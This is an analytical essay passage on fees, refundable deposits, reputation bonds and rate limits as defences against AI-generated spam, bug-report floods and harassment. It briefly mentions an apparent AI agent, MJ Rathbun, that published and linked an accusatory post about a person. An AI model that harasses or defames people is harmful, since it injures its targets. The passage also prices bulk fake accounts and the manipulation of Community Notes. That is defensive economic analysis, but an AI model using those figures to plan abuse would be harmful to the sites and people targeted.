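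Without the fee, the scheme described earlier would have cost about $7,000 for 2,000 fake papers at roughly $3.33 each. The fee would add $200,000, but only if the conference could tell that the papers came from the same people. IJCAI-ECAI's organisers said they would assess the results carefully, but there seems to be no public count of submissions that would show whether the fee worked.

Some journals have also started charging. The *California Management Review* introduced fees of $75 to $150 in September 2026, citing a sharp rise in submissions, after limits on submissions had not been enough. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* announced a $100 fee for professionals who aren't members of APPAM, the association behind it, and $40 for students. Its reasons included falling royalties and growing submissions.

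Economics journals have charged such fees for much longer. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge for submission, with a median fee of $143. Of the top 50 journals, 68% charge, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. If fees keep out machine-written papers, submissions should have grown more slowly in economics than in fields where submitting is free.

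Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, found that submissions grew much less at economics and finance journals and conferences than at ICLR, a large AI conference where they have grown by as much as 60% in a year. He does not attribute the difference to fees. AI researchers have many new questions to study as well as new tools, and economists may hesitate to submit a paper they barely understand because they expect to have to defend it to colleagues. Fourie likewise cautions that a list of prices can't show how authors respond to them.

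### The fee that would stop each attack

Suppose an attack is worth $100 to someone with a grudge, whether it consists of 10,000 messages, 50 messages or one post. Ignoring the cost of the AI, the attacker would break even at a fee of one cent per message for 10,000 messages, $2 per message for 50, and $100 for a single post.

An ordinary user who sends 40 emails a day sends 14,600 a year. If the charge applies only to the first message to a stranger, a user who writes to 100 strangers a year pays for only 100 messages. The last column instead assumes a fee per account, on a site that closes each abusive account after 20 messages. The flood then requires 500 accounts, the campaign three and the single post one.

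| Attack | Fee per message that stops it | Ordinary user's yearly bill for all messages | Yearly bill if only strangers pay | One-time fee per account that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of 10,000 messages | 1 cent | $146 | $1 | 20 cents |
| Campaign of 50 messages | $2 | $29,200 | $200 | $33 |
| Single post | $100 | $1.46 million | $10,000 | $100 |

A small fee can stop a flood if the site charges it per account or only for contacting strangers. X's $1 fee would have added $500 to the cost of this flood, five times what the flood was worth to the attacker. But an account fee that low works only if the site removes abusive accounts quickly. If each account lasted for 1,000 messages, the attacker would need only 10 accounts instead of 500, and the fee would have to be $10 to match what the flood was worth.

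A campaign of 50 messages is much harder to stop with fees. Few people would pay $200 a year to contact strangers, and a $33 joining fee would keep many people off a site they only wanted to try. None of the three fees is realistic for stopping a single post. The blackmailer in the earlier example falls in between. A $1 fee would stop the scheme, but it would cost the ordinary user $100 a year if it applied only to messages to strangers.

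### Who can't afford to pay

The same fee is a much heavier burden for some people than for others. Two dollars is about five minutes' pay for someone who earns $25 an hour and an hour's pay for someone who earns $2. A site can set lower prices in poorer countries, but people without a bank card may be unable to pay even one cent online.

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) shows how cheap AI can make this worse. As authors produce more papers, a journal that relies on a fee to keep its workload constant has to keep raising the fee. The most price-sensitive authors submit fewer and fewer papers, and eventually none.

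An example with invented numbers shows this in Lawford's model. Suppose a journal can review an average of two papers per author, authors know which of their own papers are best, and half of the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest. If every author has four papers, the fee that keeps submissions at two per author results in the more sensitive half submitting 1.3 papers each, on average, and the others 2.7. If AI lets everyone write eight papers, the fee has to rise until the more sensitive half submit nothing and the others submit four each. A limit of two papers per author would let everyone keep submitting. In this example, it would also give the journal better papers, because each author would send only their best two.

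Authors at poorly funded institutions are the most likely to drop out, as ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026) argues. Journals try to prevent this with waivers. Fourie found that 88 of the 500 economics journals waive charges for authors in low-income countries. Management Science's *Submission Fee Waivers* offers a waiver to anyone who can't pay, for any reason, and takes the author's word. That may work for researchers, who sign their papers and have reputations to protect. The operator of an anonymous agent has no such reason to be honest. When curl asked people to disclose their use of AI, they soon stopped admitting it.

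The target of an attack may also have to pay to answer it. On a site where every post costs $2, someone who replies to each of 50 hostile posts pays $100, as much as the attacker did. The site could make replies free for anyone named in another user's post. But if the accusation is on another site, the target may still have to pay to reach the same readers. Someone who wants to report an abusive employer or a dangerous doctor may be afraid to pay by card, because the payment could reveal who they are.

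### Agents with and without wallets

All these calculations assume that somebody compares the fee with what the attack is worth, but nobody does this when an agent runs unattended. A fee can still stop such an agent if it has no means of payment. One cent would then work as well as $100, so the site can set the fee low enough that most people would hardly notice it.

This may be a small fee's most useful effect against agents, but it weakens as people give their agents access to money. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Such an agent could pay a one-cent posting fee without stopping, and its owner might not notice until the bank statement arrived.

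Once an agent can pay, a fee deters harassment only if the amount discourages the agent or its owner from paying. A fee has one advantage over a computing puzzle, which the browser solves without involving the model. A payment page normally states the price, so the agent can consider it or check with its owner before paying. It may instead treat the payment as one more step in its task.

Owners can keep fees as a partial barrier by limiting what an agent may spend. With a limit of $5 a month, an agent could send 500 messages at one cent each or two at $2. That would stop a flood of messages but not a single damaging post. If the owner has to approve every payment, the agent can't post on a paid site until the owner has had a chance to see what it is doing. This would only briefly delay an owner who is willing to approve the attack.

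### Sites that charge nothing

Even if an attacker refuses to pay a fee, the attack may only move elsewhere. Fourie describes the same problem with journals, where an author who doesn't want to pay one journal's fee can send the paper to the next-best one. The most the author will pay therefore depends on how much better the first journal is. A fee reduces reviewers' total work only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reviews.

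The same reasoning applies to an attacker choosing a website. If the attack is worth v₁ on a site that charges and v₀ on a free one, any fee above v₁ − v₀ makes the attacker move. Suppose a post is worth $100 to them on a busy forum and $70 on their own website. A fee of just over $30 makes them post it on their website instead, which leaves them only $30 worse off. If they had nowhere else to publish, it would take a $100 fee to stop the attack.

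The difference between v₁ and v₀ is largest for private messages, because an attacker can't fill someone's inbox by writing on another website. The attacker might try a different messaging service, but the target uses only a few and could charge strangers on each. The difference can be very small for a public accusation, because a search engine can lead readers to a page that was free to post as easily as to one that wasn't. A fee for commenting on GitHub might have stopped MJ Rathbun from linking to its post there, but it wouldn't have stopped it from publishing the post.

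## Deposits that are lost for abuse

With a deposit, someone can read the message before deciding whether the sender gets the money back, whereas a site has to charge a fee before anyone has read it.

### The attention bond

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2004), in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed letting people who receive email set such deposits themselves. They called the deposit an attention bond. It works like this:

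1. The recipient sets a price for strangers and keeps a list of contacts who can write without a deposit.
2. When a stranger writes, the recipient's mail server holds back the message and tells the sender the price.
3. The sender places that amount with an escrow company, which holds money until a deal is settled.
4. The server delivers the message, and the recipient reads it.
5. The recipient can keep the money for any reason. If they do nothing, the escrow company returns it after a set time.

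A sender who weighs gains against costs will write only if

s > c + p·φ

Here s is what the sender gains if the recipient reads the message, c is the cost of sending it, φ is the deposit and p is the chance that the recipient keeps the deposit. The deposit has the same role as the penalty F in the earlier break-even formula, except that the sender hands it over in advance, so nobody has to trace an anonymous operator to collect it.

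Suppose the deposit is $1, and recipients keep it for 2% of honest messages and 98% of abusive ones. An honest sender then loses 2 cents per message on average, and an abuser loses 98 cents. An honest sender who writes to 100 strangers a year would lose about $2, compared with $100 if the dollar were a fee. The blackmailer from the earlier example, whose messages bring in an average of $1 each, would have 2 cents left per message, so if the AI work cost 8 cents, he would lose 6 cents on each one.

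The table applies the same percentages to the three attacks from the previous section, each worth $100 to the attacker. It assumes honest senders get their deposits back after a week.

| Attack | Deposit per message that stops it | Yearly loss for someone who writes to 100 strangers | Their yearly bill with a fee | Money they have tied up at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of 10,000 messages | 1 cent | 2 cents | $1 | 2 cents |
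| Campaign of 50 messages | $2.04 | $4 | $200 | $4 |
| Single post | $102 | $204 | $10,000 | $196 |

Deposits make the biggest practical difference to the campaign of 50 messages, because many more people could accept losing $4 a year than paying $200. The single post is still a problem, because few people would put down $102 to post something, even with a 98% chance of getting it back. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that cautious senders would hold back some messages the recipient would have valued.

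It may also be hard to take the deposit from 98% of abusers, because the escrow company returns the money if the recipient does nothing. If a target can't face opening 200 abusive messages, every attacker would get a refund. A friend or an AI agent could go through the messages for the target. Keeping deposits by default during an attack would also work, but honest strangers would then lose their money too.

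### How a deposit can beat a perfect filter

A later version of the proposal, *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006), compares attention bonds with an imaginary perfect filter. The filter costs nothing, never makes a mistake and blocks every message that is not worth the recipient's trouble to read. The paper shows that recipients can still be better off with the bond, because the filter blocks some messages whose senders would pay more than enough to make up for that trouble.

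An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that sending is free and that a message is worth between nothing and $1 to its sender, with every amount equally likely. After subtracting the trouble of reading it, the message is worth between −30 and +10 cents to the recipient, again with every amount equally likely, so the average is a loss of 10 cents. If the recipient asks for b cents and always keeps the money, only senders who value their message at more than b will write. The recipient's average gain, in cents per message that someone might have sent, is

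((100 − b) / 100) × (b − 10)

The recipient gains the most, about 20 cents, when b is 55 cents. The perfect filter lets through only the quarter of messages that the recipient wants. Those are worth 5 cents each on average, so the recipient gains only 1.25 cents per message sent.

The result depends on senders having enough to gain. If no sender valued a message at more than 10 cents, the bond could not earn the recipient anything and the filter would work better. Loder and colleagues also assume that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient, and the 2004 version treats the cost of handling the payments as negligible.

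Harassment breaks these assumptions because the sender gains from the recipient's suffering, and the harm is far larger than a few cents. The target in the earlier worked example spent $250 worth of time answering one attack, so keeping a $1 deposit would still leave them $249 worse off, while a perfect filter would have spared them a private attack entirely. A deposit is therefore useful against harassment mainly if it deters the attacker from sending the message.

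In the example, the recipient keeps everyone's money, which makes the deposit a fee. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why recipients might return the money. A refund shows the sender that the recipient wants to hear from them again, and a reputation for giving refunds encourages other strangers to write. Senders with limited time may prefer recipients who charge less, and two people who expect to keep writing to each other have little reason to keep exchanging deposits. These reasons are weakest when the recipient doesn't expect to deal with the sender again.

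### Bonded Sender

Nobody seems to have tried attention bonds on a large scale, but bulk mailers did put up deposits under Bonded Sender, a scheme run by the email equipment company IronPort. According to eWeek's *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap*, IronPort planned to have each mailer leave cash with a neutral party, which would deduct a small charge when recipients reported unwanted messages. In return, mail providers that used the list of participating mailers would be more likely to deliver their messages.

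By May 2004, about 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined IronPort's Bonded Sender scheme, which covered 230 million mailboxes, as Roberts (2004) reported in *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers*. A company that sent 5 million messages a month paid $750 to apply and $2,000 a year, and posted a $1,000 bond. IronPort allowed one complaint per million messages, deducted $20 from the bond for each further complaint, and donated the money to the Internet Education Foundation.

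TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices, vetted applicants, monitored complaints and handled disputes. Microsoft had been using the list for Hotmail and MSN. Microsoft (2004) quoted TRUSTe's director as saying that some senders had failed to get onto the list and others were losing money over complaints.

A spammer could not have afforded these terms. The pharmacy spam in the Storm study broke even at a cost of about $4 per million messages, so a single $20 deduction would have wiped out the earnings from 5 million messages. The bond was a minor expense for an established company. The company in Roberts's example would have lost its full $1,000 only after 50 complaints above its monthly allowance of five, and it had already paid $2,750 in nonrefundable fees.

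Return Path, an email delivery company, acquired Bonded Sender in 2005. Its executives estimated that the scheme covered about 35% of all inboxes, according to Adweek. In April 2006 the company dropped the bond, tightened its standards and renamed the scheme Sender Score Certified, according to *Return Path Drops Bond Requirement* (Gupta, 2006). An investor in Return Path wrote in AVC's *Sender Score Certified* that the company had rebuilt the service around a database of senders' reputations. The new version was still in use in June 2015, when laura's *Sender Score Certified* reported AOL joining.

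These accounts don't explain why Return Path gave up the bond, but a likely reason is that it added little to the threat of removal from the list. A large retailer that was removed would lose easier access to a third of the world's inboxes, which was probably worth much more than $1,000. Some people who relied on the list may not have noticed the change. In Apache's *Bug 5977* (2008), a discussion among people working on the spam filter SpamAssassin, one participant defended trusting listed senders because a spammer among them "will lose real money".

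### Hijackers and fraudsters

IronPort dealt with a few dozen well-known companies. A system open to everyone would also attract people who want to steal deposits or spend someone else's. Lim warned in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) that hijacked computers might make the idea unworkable, because a criminal could send mail from a stranger's computer and the owner would lose the deposits. Loder and colleagues had mentioned this danger in 2004.

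A limit on how much each account can lose would contain the damage from hijacking. If the limit is $5 and the deposit is $1, a hijacker who wants to send 10,000 abusive messages needs 2,000 accounts. Each owner unfairly loses $5, but the loss gives them a reason to investigate, a warning that the owners of the computers in the Storm botnet didn't get.

An AI agent with access to its operator's money can also lose deposits without the operator choosing to send anything. A posting fee appears on the operator's statement whether the agent is helping people or insulting them, but a lost deposit shows that someone objected. An operator who had not been following the agent might then check what it was writing. This would not help with an operator who already knew, like MJ Rathbun's.

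One of John Levine's other objections in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008) was that fraudsters would invite people to write to them and keep the deposits. A fake job advertisement that drew 1,000 applications with $1 deposits would earn $1,000. Giving the kept deposits to charity, as IronPort did, removes that motive. Loder and colleagues similarly suggest giving the money to a charity or the government.

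But then the recipient no longer gets paid for reading unwanted messages. In the example above, a recipient who can't keep the deposits does best by setting them so high that nobody writes. That leaves them with nothing, while the perfect filter still gives them 1.25 cents per message. The result that a bond can beat a perfect filter therefore depends on letting recipients profit from deposits, which also attracts fraudsters.

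### Payment costs and people without bank accounts

Levine also thought the payment system would cost too much to build. PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day in 2008, and by his estimate, deposits on one email in a hundred would have required about a thousand times as many. Every mail provider would also have had to know which banks to trust, because criminals could set up fake banks that confirmed deposits but never paid.

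These difficulties are much smaller when a single website holds all the deposits. Members can pay in a balance once, and the site can set aside part of it for each message and release it later without a new card payment. Cantina, a platform where researchers report security flaws, already requires a balance for some of its programs. Researchers used to pay in cryptocurrency, but most now use the card processor Stripe. Levine's objection is still serious for email between thousands of independent providers.

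Modern payment systems have done less for people who have no money or no account. Levine wrote that $2 could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might also have no way to pay it. A refund doesn't help someone who can't put down the deposit. Cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank account, but the person still has to buy some and know how to use it. Code4rena's *Bounties*, the rules of another security platform, require researchers to have a digital wallet containing both the deposit and enough of a second currency to cover the transaction fee.

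Levine argued more broadly that a deposit system needs a reliable way to identify senders, and that anyone who can identify senders can deal with spam more directly by tracking their reputations. The history of Bonded Sender supports him. His argument is weaker for first-time senders, because they have no record to check.

### Deposits for bug reports

The clearest examples of deposits in use today come from bug bounties. Many bounties, including curl's, have received large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen, whose company had spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports, proposed a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an honest attempt. He recognised that a scammer could set up a fake bounty to collect deposits, much as Levine had warned about email.

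The platforms differ in how they treat honest mistakes. In Cantina's example, a researcher deposits $100 and gets it back if the report is valid or describes a real problem that the program doesn't cover, but loses it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. Code4rena asks for 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency) and keeps it if the report is invalid, even if the researcher believed it. This rule is harsher, but judges don't have to decide how hard the researcher tried.

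Whether a $25 deposit is enough depends on the reward for a valid report. Suppose the reward is $1,000. Someone who submits chatbot answers with a 1% chance of being right would earn an average of $10 per report and lose almost $25 in deposits, so they would lose money overall. With a 5% chance, they would earn $50 and lose about $24, and the deposit would have to exceed about $53 to stop them. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time would lose an average of $10 per report but earn $600. Someone who is attacked and posts a correction on a public forum earns no such reward.

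The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, charges a fee instead. Anyone reporting a flaw must first destroy a small amount of the currency, so there are no refunds to argue about. Cohen accepted that disputes over who had been "earnest" might force programs to charge a fee too. The fee has not kept reports to a manageable number, since the foundation warns on its submission form that replies may take several days because of a large increase in reports. There might have been more without the fee, but neither the foundation nor the two platforms seem to have published figures that would show its effect.

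### When experts leave

Deposits may also drive away the people a program most needs. In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) model this problem mathematically as a race between experts who report flaws and criminals who exploit them. In the model, experts take part only if their expected reward covers the cost of doing so, which rises with deposits, identity checks and demands for working demonstrations. Criminals face none of these costs because they never use the platform.

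When stricter rules leave fewer experts searching, criminals find more of the serious flaws first, which costs the software company money. But the company also has fewer reports to check and fewer rewards to pay. Oyama and colleagues describe the work of checking with a number β, which combines how long each report takes to check with how many reports the experts' searching produces.

In the main example, the cost of taking part rises enough to reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9. The company's total costs would then rise by 9% if checking reports took no work, but fall by about 6% if β were 0.4. The company breaks even when β is about 0.21. If a successful attack did more than three times as much damage, the break-even point would rise to about 0.85. Companies that would lose the most from an attack are therefore the most likely to suffer from stricter rules.

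These results assume that the company doesn't change its rewards when the rules change. A company that can adjust them never gains from the stricter rules in the main example, because it could always discourage reports by paying less. The platform might not notice the harm, because its figures for individual researchers improve while the software becomes less safe. With fewer competitors, each remaining expert is about a third more likely to find a given flaw first.

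However, the model leaves out worthless reports, which are the reason platforms introduced deposits, so it shows a drawback of deposits without their main benefit. Its numbers are also illustrative. With a more realistic figure for criminals' gains, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. Oyama and colleagues would prefer a filter that removes only bad reports, but recognise that one is hard to build.

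In the same way, a forum that required deposits could lose useful contributors, such as a former colleague who knows that an accusation against the victim is false. The attacker, like the criminals in the model, could avoid the deposit by publishing on a free website.

### Who judges a public attack

The recipient of a private message can decide whether to return the sender's deposit, but a public post has no single recipient. If anyone named in a post could keep the author's deposit, a restaurant could take money from everyone who gave it a bad review. Someone else has to judge whether a public post is abusive, and their time costs money.

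Let J be the cost of judging one reported post and u the share of reported posts that turn out to be abusive. The lost deposits cover the cost of judging only if each is at least

J / u

A moderator might take 10 minutes to recognise an obvious threat, which would cost about $4 at $25 an hour. If half of the reported posts were abusive, a deposit of just over $8 would cover the work. Checking whether an accusation is true might take three hours, which would require a deposit of $150. Deposits could pay for removing obvious abuse, but not for investigating accusations like those against Shambaugh.

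Attackers could also try to make their target lose a deposit. If a site kept the deposit whenever enough users reported a post, someone with 300 bots could punish a critic by having them all report the critic's post. A company with lawyers could dispute every complaint about it, and many customers would give up before the case was decided. If wrongful decisions raised an honest critic's chance of losing a $102 deposit from 2% to 20%, the average cost of posting would rise from about $2 to about $20. As that cost rose, people who post mainly to warn others might stop well before someone willing to pay $100 to pursue a grudge.

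A jury chosen at random would make it harder for a mob to control the result. Suppose hostile accounts make up 10% of a site's members. If the site picks five jurors at random and a majority decides, the chance that at least three are hostile is less than 1%. If jurors could volunteer, the same accounts might fill every seat. Random selection stops working when the hostile share is large enough. At 40%, the chance of a hostile majority is about 32%. Five jurors who each spend 10 minutes on a case use about $21 worth of time, five times as much as one moderator.

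The site could instead let one moderator decide and allow the author to appeal. At Code4rena, the company that runs the bounty judges each report, and a researcher who disagrees can ask for a new decision. Code4rena's staff then choose judges, who may be independent and whose decision is final. But under the rules, this happens "with permission from the sponsor", the company whose decision the researcher is challenging. Another platform, Sherlock, is fairer to the researcher because companies agree in advance to accept the outcome of its dispute process. An author who criticizes a powerful person would need at least that much protection.

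Whoever decides whether a deposit is lost should not profit from the decision. A site that kept lost deposits as revenue would earn more by ruling against its users. If the money went to the target of the abuse, people might provoke abuse or report honest critics to collect it. Sending the money to an unrelated charity avoids both problems but leaves the site to pay for judging the cases.

Deposits are least suitable for places that take complaints. Loder and colleagues warn against using attention bonds for suggestion boxes and anonymous tip lines, because any obstacle could keep valuable information from reaching the organisation. A licensing board has the same reason to avoid deposits, and would also be asking patients to risk money on whether it believes them over their doctor.

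### Reputation instead of money

People can also put their standing at risk. A reputation bond of this kind consists of privileges that an account earns slowly through good behaviour and loses quickly if it abuses others. One reader's comment under Stenberg's post about AI slop proposed a small refundable fee that only newcomers without enough reputation would pay. Several security platforms already treat newcomers differently, without charging them. Oyama and colleagues list some of their rules:

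- Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward.
- Code4rena sets stricter limits for researchers with a poor record of valid reports.
- Sherlock withholds rewards from researchers with too few valid reports or too low a share of them.
- The Node.js software project does not accept reports from new researchers on HackerOne who have no record there.

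The value of such a reputation is roughly the monthly value of its privileges multiplied by the months it takes to earn them back. Suppose a forum publishes trusted members' posts immediately but checks everyone else's first, and a member would pay $5 a month to avoid the wait. If regaining that trust takes a year, the member has about $60 to lose, despite never having paid anything. An attack worth $20 to them is not worth making if the chance of losing their standing is more than one in three. An attack worth $100 would be worth making even if they were certain to lose their standing.

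Using reputation as the deposit works for people without bank accounts and leaves no money for a fraudster to steal. But it has no effect on a fake account that starts with no reputation, unless the site restricts what new accounts can do. AI agents may also be able to build reputation cheaply. At the token prices assumed earlier, an agent could write a harmless 200-word post every day for a year for less than $5. Reputation is harder to fake if it depends on something other people have checked, such as the valid reports Sherlock requires.

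Taking away standing quickly also makes mistakes more serious. If moderators wrongly punished one in every 1,000 honest posts, someone who posted 500 times a year would have a 39% chance of losing their standing within a year. The site could remove privileges gradually, but someone with a trusted account could then attack several times before losing every privilege.

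## Rate limits and the price of new accounts

A site can also set a rate limit, which caps how many actions any account or address may take in a given time, whatever its standing. A rate limit takes little work to run because the site doesn't have to handle payments or decide who is in the wrong. But an attacker who reaches the limit can switch to a new account, so the protection depends on how much money or effort it takes to open one.

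### How a rate limit works

Many sites use a method called the token bucket, in which a token is a permission to act and has nothing to do with the tokens that AI companies charge for. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to B tokens. The site adds r tokens a day until the bucket is full, each post uses one, and an account with an empty bucket has to wait. In any period of t days, the account can post at most

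B + r·t

times. The size of the bucket allows short bursts, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. With B = 10 and r = 10, someone can post 10 times during a lively evening's discussion, but can't average much more than 10 posts a day over a month.

With these settings, one account would need 999 days to send the flood of 10,000 messages from the earlier examples. The campaign of 50 messages would take four days, and a single post would go out immediately. MJ Rathbun needed only one blog post and one comment linking to it, and no limit that ordinary users would tolerate could have prevented either.

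Limiting the number of messages may also lead people to put more into each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers how patent offices, courts and journals could cope with growing numbers of machine-written submissions. The preprint server arXiv, for example, limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. Naito expects people who write with AI to respond to such limits by making each submission longer and denser, since the extra length takes them little effort. A harasser limited to one complaint a month to a licensing board could likewise make it 80 pages long.

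A site can also apply the limit to the target's inbox. If the target accepts 20 messages a day from strangers, an attacker can't get more than 20 through, however many accounts they have. But the attacker's messages then crowd out those from other strangers. If 1,000 hostile messages and five honest ones arrive on the same day and the site delivers 20 at random, each honest message has about a 2% chance of getting through.

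### The price hidden in a limit

Suppose an account costs a dollars, the site allows L posts a day, and it bans an abusive account after T days. The attacker gets L·T posts from each account, so each post costs

a / (L·T)

If an account costs 30 cents and can make 10 posts a day for three days before it is banned, each post costs the attacker one cent. The rate limit therefore works like a charge per post, except that the attacker pays it to whoever sells the accounts. The table shows what this would add to the cost of the three earlier attacks, each worth $100 to the attacker.

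| Posts per account before the ban | Price per post | Flood of 10,000 messages | Campaign of 50 messages | Single post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10 a day for 50 days) | 0.06 cents | $6 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 30 (10 a day for 3 days) | 1 cent | $100 | 60 cents | 30 cents |
| 3 (1 a day for 3 days) | 10 cents | $1,000 | $5.10 | 30 cents |
| 1 (ban after the first post) | 30 cents | $3,000 | $15 | 30 cents |

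Strict limits and quick bans can make the flood unprofitable, but not the campaign, because a post never costs more than the account that sends it. Even if the site banned every account after one post, the campaign would remain worthwhile until accounts cost $2 each.

Rate limits also make it more expensive to send messages quickly. At 10 posts a day per account, sending all 10,000 messages in one day takes 1,000 accounts and costs $300, however slow the site is to ban them. An attacker whose accounts last 50 days would need only 20, but the target and the moderators would have seven weeks to respond.

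Platforms may take longer than three days to ban an account. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake likes, comments and followers for test posts they had written. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. After five weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The Russian network VKontakte had removed 96%, X 82% and TikTok only 4%.

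If platforms remove accounts at a steady rate, losing half of them in five weeks implies an average life of about 50 days, as in the first row of the table. The figure for X implies about 20 days. Accounts that harass people may disappear sooner, because targets report them, whereas few people report fake likes.

A site could set a stricter limit for new accounts only, which would spare established members. However, the target of the harassment may also have a new account. Someone who joins a forum to answer 50 accusations, but can post only once a day, will need 50 days to answer them all.

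### What a false account costs

Most large platforms send a code to a new user's phone to check that a real person is signing up. Dealers sell these verifications in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index collects their prices every day for more than 500 platforms. Its creators analysed a year of the data in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column assumes 30 posts per account.

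| Country or platform | Average price of one verification | Price per post |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 16 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 11 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.9 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.3 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.3 cents |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | 3.4 cents |
| Telegram | $0.89 | 3 cents |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 | 0.4 cents |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 | 0.3 cents |

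The 30 cents in the earlier example is therefore realistic for many platforms. The Jerusalem Post reports that a throwaway number typically costs less, and quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calling the costs "absolutely trivial". The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* gives a higher typical price of around 50 cents.

Buying a verification does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If buyers had to pay for failures, they would pay for about five attempts per account with the worse provider. But finished accounts can be cheaper than these average prices suggest. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices from about 1 to 72 euro cents, depending on the platform, with Instagram and X the cheapest.

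The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. But these rules do little to protect a target in Japan whose attacker uses Facebook, where an account registered in Russia can post about anyone. They help more on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show the account's phone number and therefore its country. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think the rise came from people buying local numbers for influence campaigns.

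Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that finished accounts cost more in 2025 than in 2024 on every platform for which they had both years' prices. They take this partly as a sign that platforms are making fake accounts harder to create. But the lowest verification prices rose only for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while they fell for X and VKontakte and stayed the same for TikTok.

Governments have also acted against the dealers. In April 2025 Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that dealers use. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, dealers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. AI may push prices down. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is making phone farms much easier to run.

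### Why accounts are cheaper in bulk

In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many false identities to escape limits set per identity. A site that requires a phone number for each account may assume that 100 accounts cost an attacker 100 times as much as one. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show how much this can overestimate the cost when one phone number, device or internet address can serve several accounts.

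Let K be the cost of something that accounts can share, and c the cost that the attacker has to pay again for each account. If one shared item can serve up to m accounts, then g accounts cost

K·⌈g/m⌉ + g·c

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. When a single item serves all of them, this is simply K + g·c. Suppose K is $20, c is 50 cents and an attacker wants 100 accounts. The total is $70, or 70 cents per account, while an honest newcomer who wants one account pays $20.50. If each account lasts for 30 posts, the attacker pays about 2 cents per post, although the site may believe the price is 68 cents.

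Raising the wrong cost makes this worse for honest people and hardly affects the attacker:

| Change | Honest newcomer pays | Attacker pays per account |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20.50 | $0.70 |
| Shared cost rises by $20 | $40.50 | $0.90 |
| Cost per account rises by $20 | $40.50 | $20.70 |
| Each shared item can serve only five accounts | $20.50 | $4.50 |

Limiting how many accounts can share an item looks best here, because newcomers pay nothing extra. However, the site has to record which accounts belong together, which reduces privacy, and a family with one phone may reach the limit. The site also can't detect when the same item is used on other services. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.

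Maleki and colleagues tested their model on phone-verified Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. Assuming that every account needed its own phone number overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, but verifying one with its own number would have cost at least 14.6 cents, so dealers must have used each number for several accounts or found a cheaper option. The model uses old prices and leaves out some options, such as free internet phone numbers, so it is better evidence that sharing numbers matters than of what accounts cost today.

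Someone with a grudge who sets up a single account alone gets none of this saving and would pay the same $20.50 as the newcomer. But a dealer who has already spread the $20 over 100 accounts can sell that person one for not much more than 70 cents.

### The cost of a false consensus

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, depends heavily on the price of accounts. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A harasser might want to add a false note to the target's posts or remove an accurate one from a post attacking the target.

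*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that changing the outcome for one note on X could cost about $30.50: $30 for ten accounts, based on phone plans at $3 a month, and 50 cents for the time spent voting. The estimate comes from simulations on X's published data, and no real notes were manipulated. Fewer than 10 ratings would have been enough to change the outcome for up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores.

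At this price, an attack worth $100 to the attacker would still be profitable, but one worth $20 would not. The attacker could lower the cost per note by using the same accounts against several notes within the month, though accounts that repeatedly work together are easier to detect. The estimate covers only the core of the system. X has other safeguards that would raise the cost, and genuine volunteers may vote a bad note down again once it appears.

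The phone plans make up nearly all the cost because Community Notes accepts only numbers from trusted carriers. These numbers cost $3 a month each, 30 times the average price of verifying an ordinary X account. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter checks would exclude genuine volunteers.

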